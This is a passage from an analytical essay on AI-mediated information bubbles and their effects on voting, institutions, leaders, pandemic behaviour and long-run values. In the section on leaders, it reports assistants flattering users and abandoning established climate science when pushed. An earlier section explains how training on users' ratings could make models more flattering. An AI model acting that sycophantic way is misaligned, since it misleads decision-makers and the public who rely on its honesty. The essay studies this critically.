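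The Amish fit this objection fairly well, because few of them vote and hardly any run large companies or government departments. The Haredim also shut out much of secular culture, but most of them vote, and their parties have often sat in Israel's governing coalitions and bargained for the state support that lets so many Haredi men study full time. A community can therefore close itself to outside ideas and keep a good deal of power over outsiders. How much power it keeps depends on which ties its members cut. An AI-mediated bubble cuts off information, but it leaves a person's vote, money and job as they were.

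### Votes, money and jobs

People inside bubbles might still vote, because voting takes little time and an assistant could make it quicker by recommending candidates who match their views. In the scenario that ends with a homeschool group in the year 3000, members might keep their votes for ever. The right to vote could be limited to people who were alive when AI transformed the world, to stop closed groups and others from gaining power by having more descendants. But if nobody died either, a group with 5 per cent of the votes would keep that share permanently. By voting together, its members could settle any question on which everyone else was split more evenly than about 53 to 47. This is speculation, and such people might instead be an irrelevant minority.

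Property can also keep its owner influential. In the past, owners who neglected their affairs tended to lose wealth relative to others. If someone's investments earn 2 percentage points a year less than everyone else's, her share of total wealth halves in about 35 years. An AI agent could prevent this by investing competently. It could also vote at shareholder meetings and make donations, treating her beliefs as standing instructions, even if she never read the news. If she had become certain that a particular vaccine was poison, the agent could fund a campaign against it for decades without her ever encountering a counterargument.

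Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that ownership will keep giving people control. They describe a future in which people live well on investments or public payments while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions, perhaps too quickly for anyone to follow. Owners would then have an income but little influence, whether or not they lived in bubbles.

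People also influence AI companies through what they use and pay for, and withdrawal can increase this kind of influence. If a fifth of an assistant's users have withdrawn, and they use it five times as much as everyone else, they account for 56 per cent of all use. If the company trains later models on users' ratings, and heavier users leave proportionately more of them, most of the ratings come from people in bubbles. Since people often prefer agreeable answers, these ratings may well favour flattery. People who had never withdrawn would then get a more flattering assistant too. Personalisation limits this effect, because a company that can treat each user differently has less reason to flatter everyone.

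People in bubbles may still influence institutions through their jobs, for example by inspecting bridges, setting exams or drafting regulations. An AI assistant can directly affect the regulations its user drafts. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) expects AI tools to influence how people write laws, and thinks this gives the companies that make the tools a chance to control more of society. If AI takes over most work, as it does in the homeschool scenario, jobs will matter less. Employees' bubbles are therefore mainly a danger before that happens, whereas people could keep influence through votes and property for much longer.

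### How many bubble voters would change a result?

Suppose a country votes on a question with a right answer, such as which of two plans would better contain an epidemic. Each engaged voter picks the better plan with probability p, and a share b of voters live in bubbles. The damage from bubbles depends mostly on whether the people in them all make the same mistake.

If voters in bubbles all pick the worse plan, correct votes come only from engaged voters, and the correct share is (1 − b)p. The better plan wins only if this share is more than half, which requires b < 1 − 1/(2p). When p is 0.6, the majority picks the worse plan once more than 16.7 per cent of voters live in bubbles. When p is 0.52, the limit is 3.8 per cent.

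If the bubble voters split evenly instead, the share of correct votes is (1 − b)p + b/2. As long as p is above one half, the better plan still wins unless everyone withdraws. The table shows the share of correct votes when 30 per cent of the electorate live in bubbles.

| What people in bubbles do | Engaged voters right 60% of the time | Engaged voters right 52% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 60% | 52% |
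| Vote, and split evenly | 57% | 51.4% |
| Vote, and all pick the worse plan | 42% | 36.4% |

So the objection holds if withdrawn people stop voting, and it nearly holds if they vote but their errors are unrelated. It fails if they vote and enough of them share an error. For example, with 30 per cent of voters in bubbles and p at 0.6, the worse plan wins if 47 per cent of the bubble voters share the error and the rest split evenly. It also wins if all of them share the error but are only about half as likely to vote as everyone else.

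A large enough bloc decides the result whichever way it leans. Suppose bubble voters make up 30 per cent of the electorate and always vote as one company's model suggests. If the model is right on nine questions in ten, the electorate will be right on about nine in ten too, and the engaged majority's votes will have practically no effect on the result. This could be an improvement if engaged voters often make the same mistakes, but the whole country's accuracy would depend on one company.

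The example's optimistic view of engaged voters comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Condorcet assumed that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that their errors are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

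Real electorates are much less reliable than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another but does not make voters' errors independent, because voters share evidence, language and ways of thinking. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, in which case other voters are probably wrong too. On questions where the evidence misleads people, the typical voter is right less than half the time, and adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. The entry therefore rejects the claim that huge electorates are infallible, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better.

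Engaged voters can thus make the same mistakes even without bubbles, so voters in bubbles should be compared with this imperfect electorate rather than Condorcet's ideal one. The example also leaves out that many votes are about values and have no agreed right answer, and that legislatures, courts and parties stand between voters and most decisions.

Above all, the assumption that everyone in a bubble makes the same mistake is extreme. If 30 per cent of voters moved towards the worse plan by 1 percentage point, as people did with Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot, the better plan's share of the vote would fall by 0.3 points, which would change the result only if the vote were almost tied. If they moved by 21 points, as people did after the single open conversation, its share would fall by 6.3 points, which could overturn a majority of 56 per cent. It is unclear which figure is closer to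 the effect of living in a bubble, where the AI is persuasive and also supplies the news.

### Officials who share a bubble

Distorting a government department takes far fewer people than distorting an election. A small calculation shows how much harm private bubbles can do when they resemble one another, as the staff's bubbles do in Forethought's sketch.

Suppose five officials review a proposal with a serious flaw, and each has a 70 per cent chance of noticing it. If their errors are independent, a majority notices the flaw 84 per cent of the time, and all five miss it only about once in 400 reviews. If their bubbles are so similar that they always agree, they notice it 70 per cent of the time and all miss it the other 30 per cent. Each official is as competent as before, but the department has lost most of the benefit of having five reviewers. Losing dissent is especially harmful because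 even one official who sees a problem can ask for a delay or send the proposal back.

Institutions have long guarded against people thinking alike by hiring outside auditors, letting opposing lawyers argue, publishing their reasons and inviting objections. These defences work only if the person checking has different information from the person being checked. An auditor who uses the same assistant as the department may miss the same flaw the department missed. Buying an assistant from a rival company might not help much either, if the similarity that Jiang and colleagues found between different models' answers to open-ended requests also holds for policy questions.

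Forethought offers the sketch only as a simplified illustration. Colleagues already read the same newspapers and went to the same universities, so AI bubbles would add to an existing similarity. Much depends on whether officials also use their private assistants' conclusions for tasks where the department has its own data.

### Leaders and flattering systems

Leaders had trouble getting honest information long before chatbots. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI could make this problem worse for autocrats. They were responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had argued that AI would suit authoritarian rule because a government could collect data on everyone, learn what people want and manipulate them.

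In their account, an autocrat's system is trained on unreliable data, because citizens hide their opinions to stay safe and officials falsify figures to protect their careers. The autocrat's ideology also shapes what the system looks for and how officials interpret its results, so it tends to confirm his prejudices. Democracies have biased systems too, but their citizens can protest, publish and vote, whereas an autocrat has silenced most of the people who could point out the errors.

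The underlying problem has already occurred in China without AI. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, local authorities punished a doctor who had raised the alarm, and they kept reporting "no new cases" until after important political meetings. During a campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved people from their homes into city apartments to improve the statistics.

Farrell later described the essay's arguments as plausibility claims, but in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) he also recounted a test of a similar argument. Eddie Yang, a doctoral student, applied a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content to 10 million posts from the social network Weibo. After years of censorship, users knew what not to write, so the data contained few examples of what they might write in a crisis. Training on more of the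 same data barely improved the model, but training on posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, who could write more freely, improved it significantly. A censor's AI therefore works better if there is an open society somewhere whose data it can be trained on. If bubbles and self-censorship spread everywhere, rulers would lose that source too.

However, a government can survive with poor information. One commenter on Farrell's post replied that China's has lasted since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion, because it has a loyal elite, a close bond with the army and informants who report what their neighbours say. This is a concern for the long run. Misinformed rulers' mistakes would tend to be temporary if those rulers reliably lost power, but if they can stay for decades, they may still be in power when an irreversible decision has to be made.

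A leader in a democracy can now enter a bubble in private by testing ideas on an agreeable assistant before showing them to anyone else. TechTarget describes how a chatbot could take a chief executive's initial preference, add supporting arguments, remove the inconsistencies and return it as a polished recommendation. It cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders, in which 60 per cent of executives regularly used AI. An essay carried by ArcaMax gives the more dangerous example of a general who wants to know whether an infantry division is ready to fight. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) examines AI's role in the decision to go to war.

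Assistants may give in to users even on settled facts. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users pushed back. A minister who dislikes her scientists' advice could presumably get an assistant to help her dismiss it.

None of this shows that a head of government has made a worse decision because of a flattering AI. Deloitte surveyed business leaders, who may use AI mainly to summarise documents. Ministers and generals also have staff who can contradict them, though they have always been able to choose staff who don't. An AI assistant makes it easier to avoid being contradicted, because it is available at any hour and won't resign over a disagreement.

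### If the public stops checking the powerful

People who withdraw could also affect institutions through what they stop doing. Kulveit and colleagues explain why governments have treated their citizens reasonably well, and why that might change. Their argument also applies to the economy and culture, and it doesn't depend on any AI system plotting against people or seizing power.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence institutions just by being needed. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers and police to carry out its orders, and a public that mostly obeys the law without being forced. It therefore has practical reasons to educate people, keep them healthy and avoid provoking them too far. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than elections to keep states in line with what people want. Its importance is easy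 to miss because every modern state has depended on its people in this way.

The closest existing comparison is a state funded by oil revenue. Its government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing most of its citizens, so it can ignore them. If AI did most of the work, other governments could become similar. They would tax AI companies instead of workers, and automated police and armies would not refuse orders. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. Few voters could understand the answers well enough to object.

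A public income would not solve this problem and might add to it. In the homeschool scenario, people can afford to withdraw because the state pays them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such payments make citizens depend on the state for money, when historically the state has depended on them. A congregation that lived on public money would have little to bargain with if a later government disliked its beliefs.

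In this argument, people lose influence because states stop needing them, which could happen even to a perfectly informed public. Bubbles matter here mainly because people would have to notice the change and resist it while they still could, and someone with a secure income and a delightful assistant may see nothing to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

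Many people would have to withdraw before an abuse of power was likely to go unnoticed. Suppose a million people pay some attention to the government, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of spotting a particular abuse. Somebody will almost certainly spot it. If 90 per cent of them withdraw, the chance that anyone does is still 63 per cent, but if 99 per cent withdraw, it falls to about 10 per cent. In practice, journalists, auditors and opposition politicians spot most abuses, so their withdrawal would matter more than other people's.

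The few people who stay engaged can find the facts, but getting a response is harder because it takes a larger public that will act on what they find. An official who orders something illegal has little to fear from a newspaper report if most people's assistants leave the story out or say its author is untrustworthy.

### Divided beliefs during the COVID-19 pandemic

People can also affect an institution by declining to do what it asks, and the pandemic provides a measured example. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) linked 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter records from 2017. The records predate the pandemic, so it could not have changed anyone's recorded party. The study used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people of each party, age group and county would have died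 in a normal year, then counted the deaths above that estimate.

Before vaccines were open to all adults, deaths were 19.4 per cent above the expected number among Republicans and 18.8 per cent among Democrats. From April to December 2021, when any adult could get a vaccine, the figures were 25.8 and 18.1 per cent. After adjustment for age and state, the excess among Republicans went from 0.9 percentage points below that among Democrats to 7.7 points above it. The later gap was larger in counties with lower vaccination rates and close to zero in those with the highest.

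The timing and geography suggest that differences in vaccination caused much of the gap. But the researchers did not know who had been vaccinated or what anyone had died of, and their records covered only about 83.5 per cent of deaths nationally. The gap appeared mainly in Ohio, and among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a working paper by the same researchers, gave a larger estimate of 10.4 points.

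Political views may also be linked to other differences in health. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) used data on Americans who were teenagers in the 1990s. Liberals and conservatives were about equally healthy in 2008–09, but conservatives were less healthy by 2016–18. About half of the change came from people who had switched sides, since those who became conservative were less healthy than those who became liberal. Between 2020 and 2022, 0.2 per cent of the most liberal people died of disease, and the rate among the most conservative was 1.14 percentage points higher. COVID-19 did not account for all of the difference. In a separate survey, people on the right trusted their own doctors less and were less willing to seek care, but the paper does not claim that this distrust caused the deaths.

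These figures compare people by party, so they don't show how the news affected anyone. *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Pinna, Picard and Goessmann, 2022) tested that more directly, using differences in channel numbers. People who flick through television channels tend to watch those with low numbers, and a channel's number varies from place to place for reasons that have little to do with local opinion. This made it possible to separate the effect of watching Fox News, which had broadcast doubts about the vaccines, from the views of the people who choose to watch it. In May and June 2021, an extra hour of Fox News a week in the average household reduced full vaccinations by 0.35 to 0.76 per 100 people each week. The paper found no significant effect for CNN or MSNBC.

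The effect was limited to people under 65, who had less to fear from the virus, and it had faded by the end of June. Fox News had no measurable effect on flu vaccination, so it seems to have spread doubts about one vaccine rather than a general distrust of medicine. In Nguyen's terms, this is closer to an epistemic bubble than to an echo chamber. Even this modest effect is disputed. *A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates* included more variables and found no consistent county-level link between cable news and vaccination. But one of those variables was the 2020 presidential vote, and if Fox News also affects how people vote, adjusting for the vote could hide part of its effect on vaccination.

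Brazil had a similar division. Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024) found in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* that excess deaths peaked higher in municipalities that gave more votes to Jair Bolsonaro, the president who had played down the pandemic. Because the study compared municipalities, it cannot show that the people who died were his supporters.

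Together, the studies make it likely that divided beliefs led to deaths, and somewhat likely that a slanted news source contributed. Almost nobody involved was cut off from other sources of information. Fox News viewers had doctors, colleagues and relatives who could tell them about the vaccines, and many got vaccinated. An AI-mediated bubble could remove those other sources, but we cannot tell from the pandemic how much difference that would make.

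The harm in this case fell largely on the people who refused the vaccine, which supports the objection that bubbles mostly hurt those inside them. A different disease could spread the harm more widely. Suppose each infected person would infect five others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine blocks transmission completely. The disease stops spreading once more than 80 per cent of people are immune (1 − 1/5), so a fifth of the population can keep it going by refusing. This calculation doesn't describe the COVID-19 pandemic, because those vaccines did not block transmission completely, but it shows how a minority too small to win an election can defeat a policy that needs nearly everyone's cooperation.

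### Whose beliefs matter?

A vaccination campaign depends on what most of the public believes, but a few people may be able to decide to launch a weapon or train a dangerous AI model. The information bubble around a president or a chief executive could therefore matter most.

Elites may not be able to protect their own reasoning while everyone else's gets worse. In Forethought's bad scenario, companies and countries with a lot of computing power find it easy to distract the public and evade scrutiny, but their AI systems learn from the same polluted information, so these elites become confused too. Yang's results from Weibo suggest this can happen. Alternatively, elites might keep accurate information for themselves and leave everyone else misinformed indefinitely. Forethought doesn't know which outcome is more likely, or which is worse. Confused elites could blunder into a catastrophe, whereas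 well-informed ones would have the ability and a motive to keep the public in its bubbles.

Eventually the beliefs that matter most may be those of AI systems. Forethought expects more and more to depend on how well these systems reason, and notes that their errors could have quite different causes from ours. If people can still overrule the systems, a public in bubbles could reject good advice because its own assistants disagree. Otherwise, voters' beliefs will have little direct effect. Even then, today's bubbles could matter, because what people inside them write, rate and buy affects which AI systems companies build next.

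## Would bubbles change the values that shape the future?

Factual mistakes caused most of the harm in the voting and pandemic examples. Very capable AI systems may one day get the facts right whatever the public believes, but somebody will still have to tell them what to aim for. If AI ends poverty and disease, and people go on to settle other star systems, the owners of the resources there will have to decide how to use them, and their decisions will depend largely on what they want.

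People with very different moral views agree about a lot today. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, partly explains this by noting that health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose Ruth thinks a good life is one that feels good, while Sam thinks it is one in which people get what they want. Both will vote for better hospitals. Once everybody is healthy and technology can reshape minds, Ruth might aim for a blissful state with hardly any desires, and Sam might see almost no value in it. The essay compares moral reflection to a walk in which two people who start from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

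So a bubble may do little harm to the far future by keeping people wrong about geology, but it could determine what happens to everything they own if it stops them from ever reconsidering what they want.

To call that a loss, we have to assume that some values are better than others. People who think morality is objective already do. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that everyone else can take "the correct moral view" to mean the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. He and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could reach if things went exceptionally well. They think few futures would qualify.

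### Would people choose to reflect?

On an optimistic view, bubbles are a passing problem. Much moral disagreement is about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from reasoning errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out. A good AI adviser could help with both, and could also do far more thinking than any philosopher has managed. Forethought expects that each person will eventually be able to run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years. With such help, the homeschooling parents of the year 3000 would surely learn at some point that the Earth is more than ten thousand years old, and either adapt their faith or give it up.

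The homeschool scenario instead assumes that most people would keep a belief central to their identity if it conflicted with a principle like "believe what you would believe if you were cleverer and better informed". On this view, if a superintelligent AI told a devout Christian that his faith was unfounded, he would replace the AI with an equally capable one that disagreed with it. If an AI told parents that their children would reflect better after hearing a wider range of views, they would question its idea of success. People who expect everyone to accept the conclusion of a good argument may be generalising from themselves and their friends.

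Someone might still leave a bubble by accident. A company seems unlikely to sell a chatbot that prevents its owner from ever talking to another one, so most people would sooner or later try an honest chatbot, even if just out of curiosity. If that chatbot cared about them and thought they were in a bad situation, it could persuade them to keep talking until they had thought everything through. But if expert swindlers were everywhere, sensible parents would already have an AI monitoring all their children's conversations. That AI would have to treat an honest critic much like a swindler, because both are strangers with excellent arguments who want the child to change.

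### What people say about changing

Survey evidence partly supports each side. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, asked Americans how far they agreed with eight statements, including that certain beliefs are too important to abandon however good the case against them. A sample of 539 people, matched to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, was randomly split in half. Among those who saw statements about "beliefs", 43 per cent scored at or below the midpoint of the scale, which the researchers took as a sign of resistance to evidence. Among those who saw a version about "opinions", with a few other small changes, 20.4 per cent scored that low. In an earlier sample of 375 online workers, the figure for "beliefs" was 19.2 per cent.

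Pennycook and colleagues think some people may have taken "beliefs" to mean religious beliefs. If so, most people accept that evidence should change their minds in general, and the resistance is concentrated in religion, as in the homeschool scenario. Among the online workers, those less willing to revise their beliefs also cared considerably more about tradition, loyalty, authority and purity (a correlation of 0.54). The survey therefore counts against the claim that most people would refuse to reflect, but it offers little reassurance about closed religious communities. Agreeing with a statement about open-mindedness is also much easier than giving up a faith, which can mean losing one's family.

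Values are harder to study than beliefs about facts. The closest experiments concern changes to personality. In *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. They were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to themselves, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. In the Overcoming Bias blog post *Improved Cores Unwanted*, Robin Hanson suspects that people are likewise least keen to improve the beliefs that matter most to their identity.

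But this reluctance was not very robust. When Riis and colleagues used advertising slogans that presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in changing their fundamental traits, and the gap between the two kinds of trait disappeared. An assistant could perhaps get someone to reconsider a cherished value by describing the new one as what she had really cared about all along, and a propagandist's assistant could do the same.

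People seem to regard moral beliefs as fundamental. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity* that participants expected a change in widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, to alter identity more than a change in preferences would. Someone who thinks this way may hear an offer of moral improvement as an offer to replace her with somebody else.

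People's values change whether they want them to or not. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) says that methods for fitting AI to human morality often treat people's preferences as fixed, and asks which preferences an AI should follow when they change. It also finds that methods that learn only from people's choices are poor at working out how and why someone's preferences changed. An AI built this way could not tell whether its user had grown wiser, been manipulated or answered carelessly. If it defended the values she held at 30 to be safe, it would protect her from manipulation but also keep her from growing wiser.

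### What convergence would require

Even people who reflect for a very long time may not reach the same moral view. Forethought argues that reflection alone would produce a mostly-great future only if most people with power came to hold the correct moral view and cared enough to act on it. Forethought calls this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence" and thinks it unlikely even if nothing prevents people from reflecting.

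The requirement about motivation is strict, because convergence needs people who would switch goals if they learned that another was better. Many people who help the poor believe that this is the best thing they can do, but they would carry on even if they learned otherwise, because they care about the poor and have no separate wish to do whatever is best. Politicians usually appoint advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and many people would probably use a superintelligent adviser in the same way.

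Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. The buyer may strongly suspect that, after countless years of moral reflection, they would want to spend the money on somebody else, but few people would cancel the present for that reason. Explaining the arguments might not change their mind either, because an afternoon may be too short to convince someone of what they would accept after a million years of thought. The essay compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

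Great wealth might make people more generous, since there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. People can also have selfish wants that have no limit, such as owning more galaxies than a rival.

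The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy are weak evidence that humanity is already converging, because people judge the past by their present values, so history will always appear to have been heading towards those values. Outside pressure also produced some of the agreement. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of the practice. This suggests that insular groups can change, but the church did so because it could not safely ignore the government. Many victims of past injustices could also protest and strike, unlike the roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter every day.

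Forethought's main argument is meant to hold whether or not morality is objective. If there is an objective moral truth, it may well seem alien to people. They might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of having to act on it. If there is no such truth, nothing would lead people with different starting views to the same conclusion. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are happiest, and on which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. There are a vast number of possible answers, and none would be objectively right.

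This argument depends heavily on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible. If a varied world of healthy, free and contented people would do so, rough agreement would be enough, and people seem much closer to that.

If Forethought is right, though, bubbles do less damage than an optimist would expect, because open reflection would often have failed too. Suppose widespread bubbles would halve the chance that reflection leads to a mostly-great future. If that chance is 10 per cent in an open society, bubbles would reduce it by 5 percentage points. If it is 80 per cent, they would reduce it by 40. So the people who are most hopeful about reflection have the most reason to worry about bubbles, although they often seem the least worried.

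But Forethought also argues that people should mostly act as though humans, AI systems and even aliens would broadly converge under good conditions, because efforts to improve the future achieve much more if that is true. Anyone who accepts this should give extra weight to whatever could prevent convergence. The obstacles the essay lists include false ideas that spread better than true ones. Some might be so infectious that people would adopt them just by considering them, and might also discourage any further change. A sealed community would be well protected against such ideas, unless it had already adopted one.

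### Trading with people who disagree

People don't have to agree on values if they can bargain. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling on condition that Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) made an early case for such deals between groups with different values. A group with a one in ten chance of winning everything in a struggle may do better by settling for a guaranteed tenth, especially if it can trade away the parts it doesn't want.

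The gains from trade between people with different values could be enormous in space. Suppose most people want an improved version of ordinary life, and a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible everywhere. The majority could have the whole Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Forethought considers this kind of trade the most likely route to a mostly-great future. It could work even if very few people reached the right view, perhaps as few as one in a million, or 10,000 people in a population of 10 billion.

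Bubbles look much less dangerous if groups can trade. A congregation that wants to live in its own way on Earth needs very few resources. Suppose groups like it own 90 per cent of the universe's accessible resources but care about only one planet, while a reflective minority owns the other 10 per cent. Without trade, the minority would expect the future to achieve about 10 per cent of its potential value. If the congregations sold the minority everything beyond the solar system, which they had no use for, that figure would approach 100 per cent without the minority having to change anyone's mind.

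If the congregations instead want to fill every galaxy with worshippers, they would have nothing spare to sell, and the figure would stay near 10 per cent. Two such groups would also find it hard to trade with each other. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, they want the same resources for incompatible purposes, and either would do better to trade with someone who mainly cares about nature. People with different values can sometimes share resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise. But Forethought thinks such combinations are unlikely to satisfy two groups that both want as much as possible of something very specific.

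The essay also makes a rough guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic values, they might make up about 1 per cent of everyone whose wants keep growing with their resources. If good trades were impossible, the right view would get roughly that share of the universe, and even then only if all the altruists had found the right view.

So whether trade can repair the damage depends on what the people inside the bubbles want. A community is a good trading partner if it only wants to be left alone, however mistaken its beliefs, but not if it wants to convert the universe. Groups with that goal may also be more likely to acquire resources.

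Bubbles could also hinder trades. Believers might refuse to deal with people they regard as damned, or object to what the buyers plan to do in a galaxy a billion light years away and use a majority vote to ban it. Distrust should be a smaller problem than it is today, because AI systems could look for deals and enforce unbreakable contracts.

Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he pays her. Whether or not he pays, he will think the world is worse than if she had never existed. Forethought warns that if bad things count for more than good ones, even a few large threats, if carried out, could cancel most of the future's value. If groups that could once have persuaded each other stopped listening to arguments, they would have only offers and threats left.

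The timing of a bargain also matters. Today many people would be satisfied with a comfortable life and would give up distant galaxies for very little. Once they are extremely rich, their remaining wants may be unlimited. That is a reason to bargain early, but people who have not yet worked out their values do not know what to ask for.

Together, these arguments about convergence and trade made MacAskill somewhat more hopeful. He used to think that the future, if humanity survived, would have less than 1 per cent of the value it could have. Forethought reports that he raised this to about 10 per cent, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent. On these figures, even the average future without a catastrophe loses most of its potential value, so bubbles would be one cause of loss among many.

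### Letting AI compete while people think

A 2021 proposal called "decoupling deliberation from competition" is meant to give people time to work out what they want. Competition here includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. It interferes with deliberation by favouring ideas that spread well over ideas that people would endorse after thinking about them.

Alice and Bob could agree to stop competing until they had decided what they want. But they would have to halt economic growth as well as war, since growth might give one of them an advantage later. Under decoupling, each has an AI that competes on their behalf, earning money, keeping its owner safe and gathering influence that could serve almost any purpose. Alice and Bob deliberate at their own pace, and when they know what they want, they tell the AIs how to use the money and influence. If the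 AIs do all this well enough, the conclusions Alice and Bob reach will not depend on who was winning in the meantime.

The researcher who proposed decoupling guessed that delaying the settlement of space would lose only about a billionth of its value per year, so a thousand years of thought would lose about a millionth. But people might not get that long. The researcher had in mind a decade or more, perhaps a generation, and doubted whether even that was realistic.

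The proposer acknowledged that persuasion is the proposal's weak point. Alice and Bob need to talk because each knows things the other doesn't, but every conversation gives one of them a chance to mislead the other. Alice's AI could screen what Bob tells her, but it would then control most of what she hears, and the protected space meant to let her think freely would be an AI-mediated bubble. Her AI also needs to know what she wants in order to protect it. In a strange enough situation, she may not know what she wants, and she would have to work it out before the AI could protect her deliberation.

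Another worry is that bad thinking may persist without competition to weed it out. Imagine a community that reasons terribly, regularly getting facts wrong and reaching absurd conclusions about what to do with its wealth. Today it would gradually lose ground to people with more accurate views. If a good AI managed its wealth, the community could instead spend a galaxy's worth of resources on a project that none of its members would like if they thought clearly. Others could only wait for them to come to their senses. The proposer found this scary but still favoured decoupling on balance, and hoped to keep some harmless competition, for instance between states trying to be the best place to live.

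In the discussion that followed, a critic took the worry much further. The proposer thought that a few people reason badly and that competition limits their influence. The critic suspected that nearly everyone reasons badly, and that competition is the only reason humanity has made progress at all. Modern standards of evidence came largely from the European Enlightenment, and they spread through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and to catch up economically. The critic argued that without such pressure, standards may drift at random, as fashions do, because people choose beliefs, like clothes, partly to show what sort of person they are. People also think and argue partly to gain status and allies, so if AI did all the competing, it is unclear what would keep them thinking.

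### How much could bad thinking cost?

The critic estimated that failed deliberation could easily eliminate more than half of the future's potential value. The estimate includes cases where people never recover from a bad idea and cases where they fall for one and then ask their AIs to make it permanent.

The proposer guessed that "easy" failures, meaning those that the wisest people alive today would avoid, would lose 10 per cent of all potential value, and that "hard" ones would lose another 10 per cent. Competition might halve the loss from easy failures but would do little about the hard ones. On these figures, giving up the discipline of competition would sacrifice about 5 per cent of all potential value, a great deal but much less than the critic feared. Both were guessing, and the proposer noted that the boundary between easy and hard was fuzzy. They agreed that the subject was badly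 neglected. The proposer thought it was about as important as AI alignment but received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment.

The critic and the proposer disagreed partly about how often people abandon bad ideas. The critic had watched several close acquaintances become certain that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen, and could not talk them out of it. One of them, whom the critic had trusted with a great deal of money, later feared that the COVID-19 vaccine would kill the critic. But the critic did not claim direct evidence that such decline can be permanent. The proposer saw little sign of permanent decline in history, and thought that the worst cases usually involved violence or insecure property, which decoupling is supposed to remove. The proposer conceded that communist China may have changed course only because its policies failed so badly in practice.

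They also disagreed about whether people can lock in a poor view before they recover from it. The proposer thought this would cause most of the loss from easy failures, and so favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. People could lock in their views through long lives, edited minds or an AI with permanent instructions.

A simple calculation shows how the two questions interact. Suppose everyone starts with a bad idea, nobody picks up a new one, and each person has a fixed chance of abandoning theirs each decade. The table shows how many people still hold theirs when binding becomes possible, and so make it permanent.

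| When people can bind themselves | 20% abandon it each decade | 5% abandon it each decade |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 80% | 95% |
| After 100 years | 11% | 60% |
| After 1,000 years | almost none | 0.6% |

If binding becomes possible within ten years, most people will still hold their bad ideas at that point, whichever rate is right. If it takes a century, the share who still hold them depends heavily on the rate. After a thousand years, even slow learners will nearly all have recovered, so a pessimist has to believe either that binding will come early or that people adopt new bad ideas about as fast as they drop old ones. Suppose people without a bad idea have a 5 per cent chance of acquiring one each decade. However long binding is delayed, the share who hold one will then settle at 20 per cent if the chance of abandoning it each decade is 20 per cent (5 ÷ 25), and at 50 per cent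 if that chance is 5 per cent (5 ÷ 10).

Bubbles would mainly lower the chance that someone abandons a bad idea. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that this chance is fairly high when people hear good counterarguments, but the Amish and Haredi figures suggest that it is low for beliefs that hold a community together. Values are probably more like those communal beliefs, because a mistaken value doesn't cause practical failures that reveal the mistake. The critic's case is therefore stronger for values than for facts. It still doesn't support a figure as high as half, because even people with poor values might trade away what they don't need.

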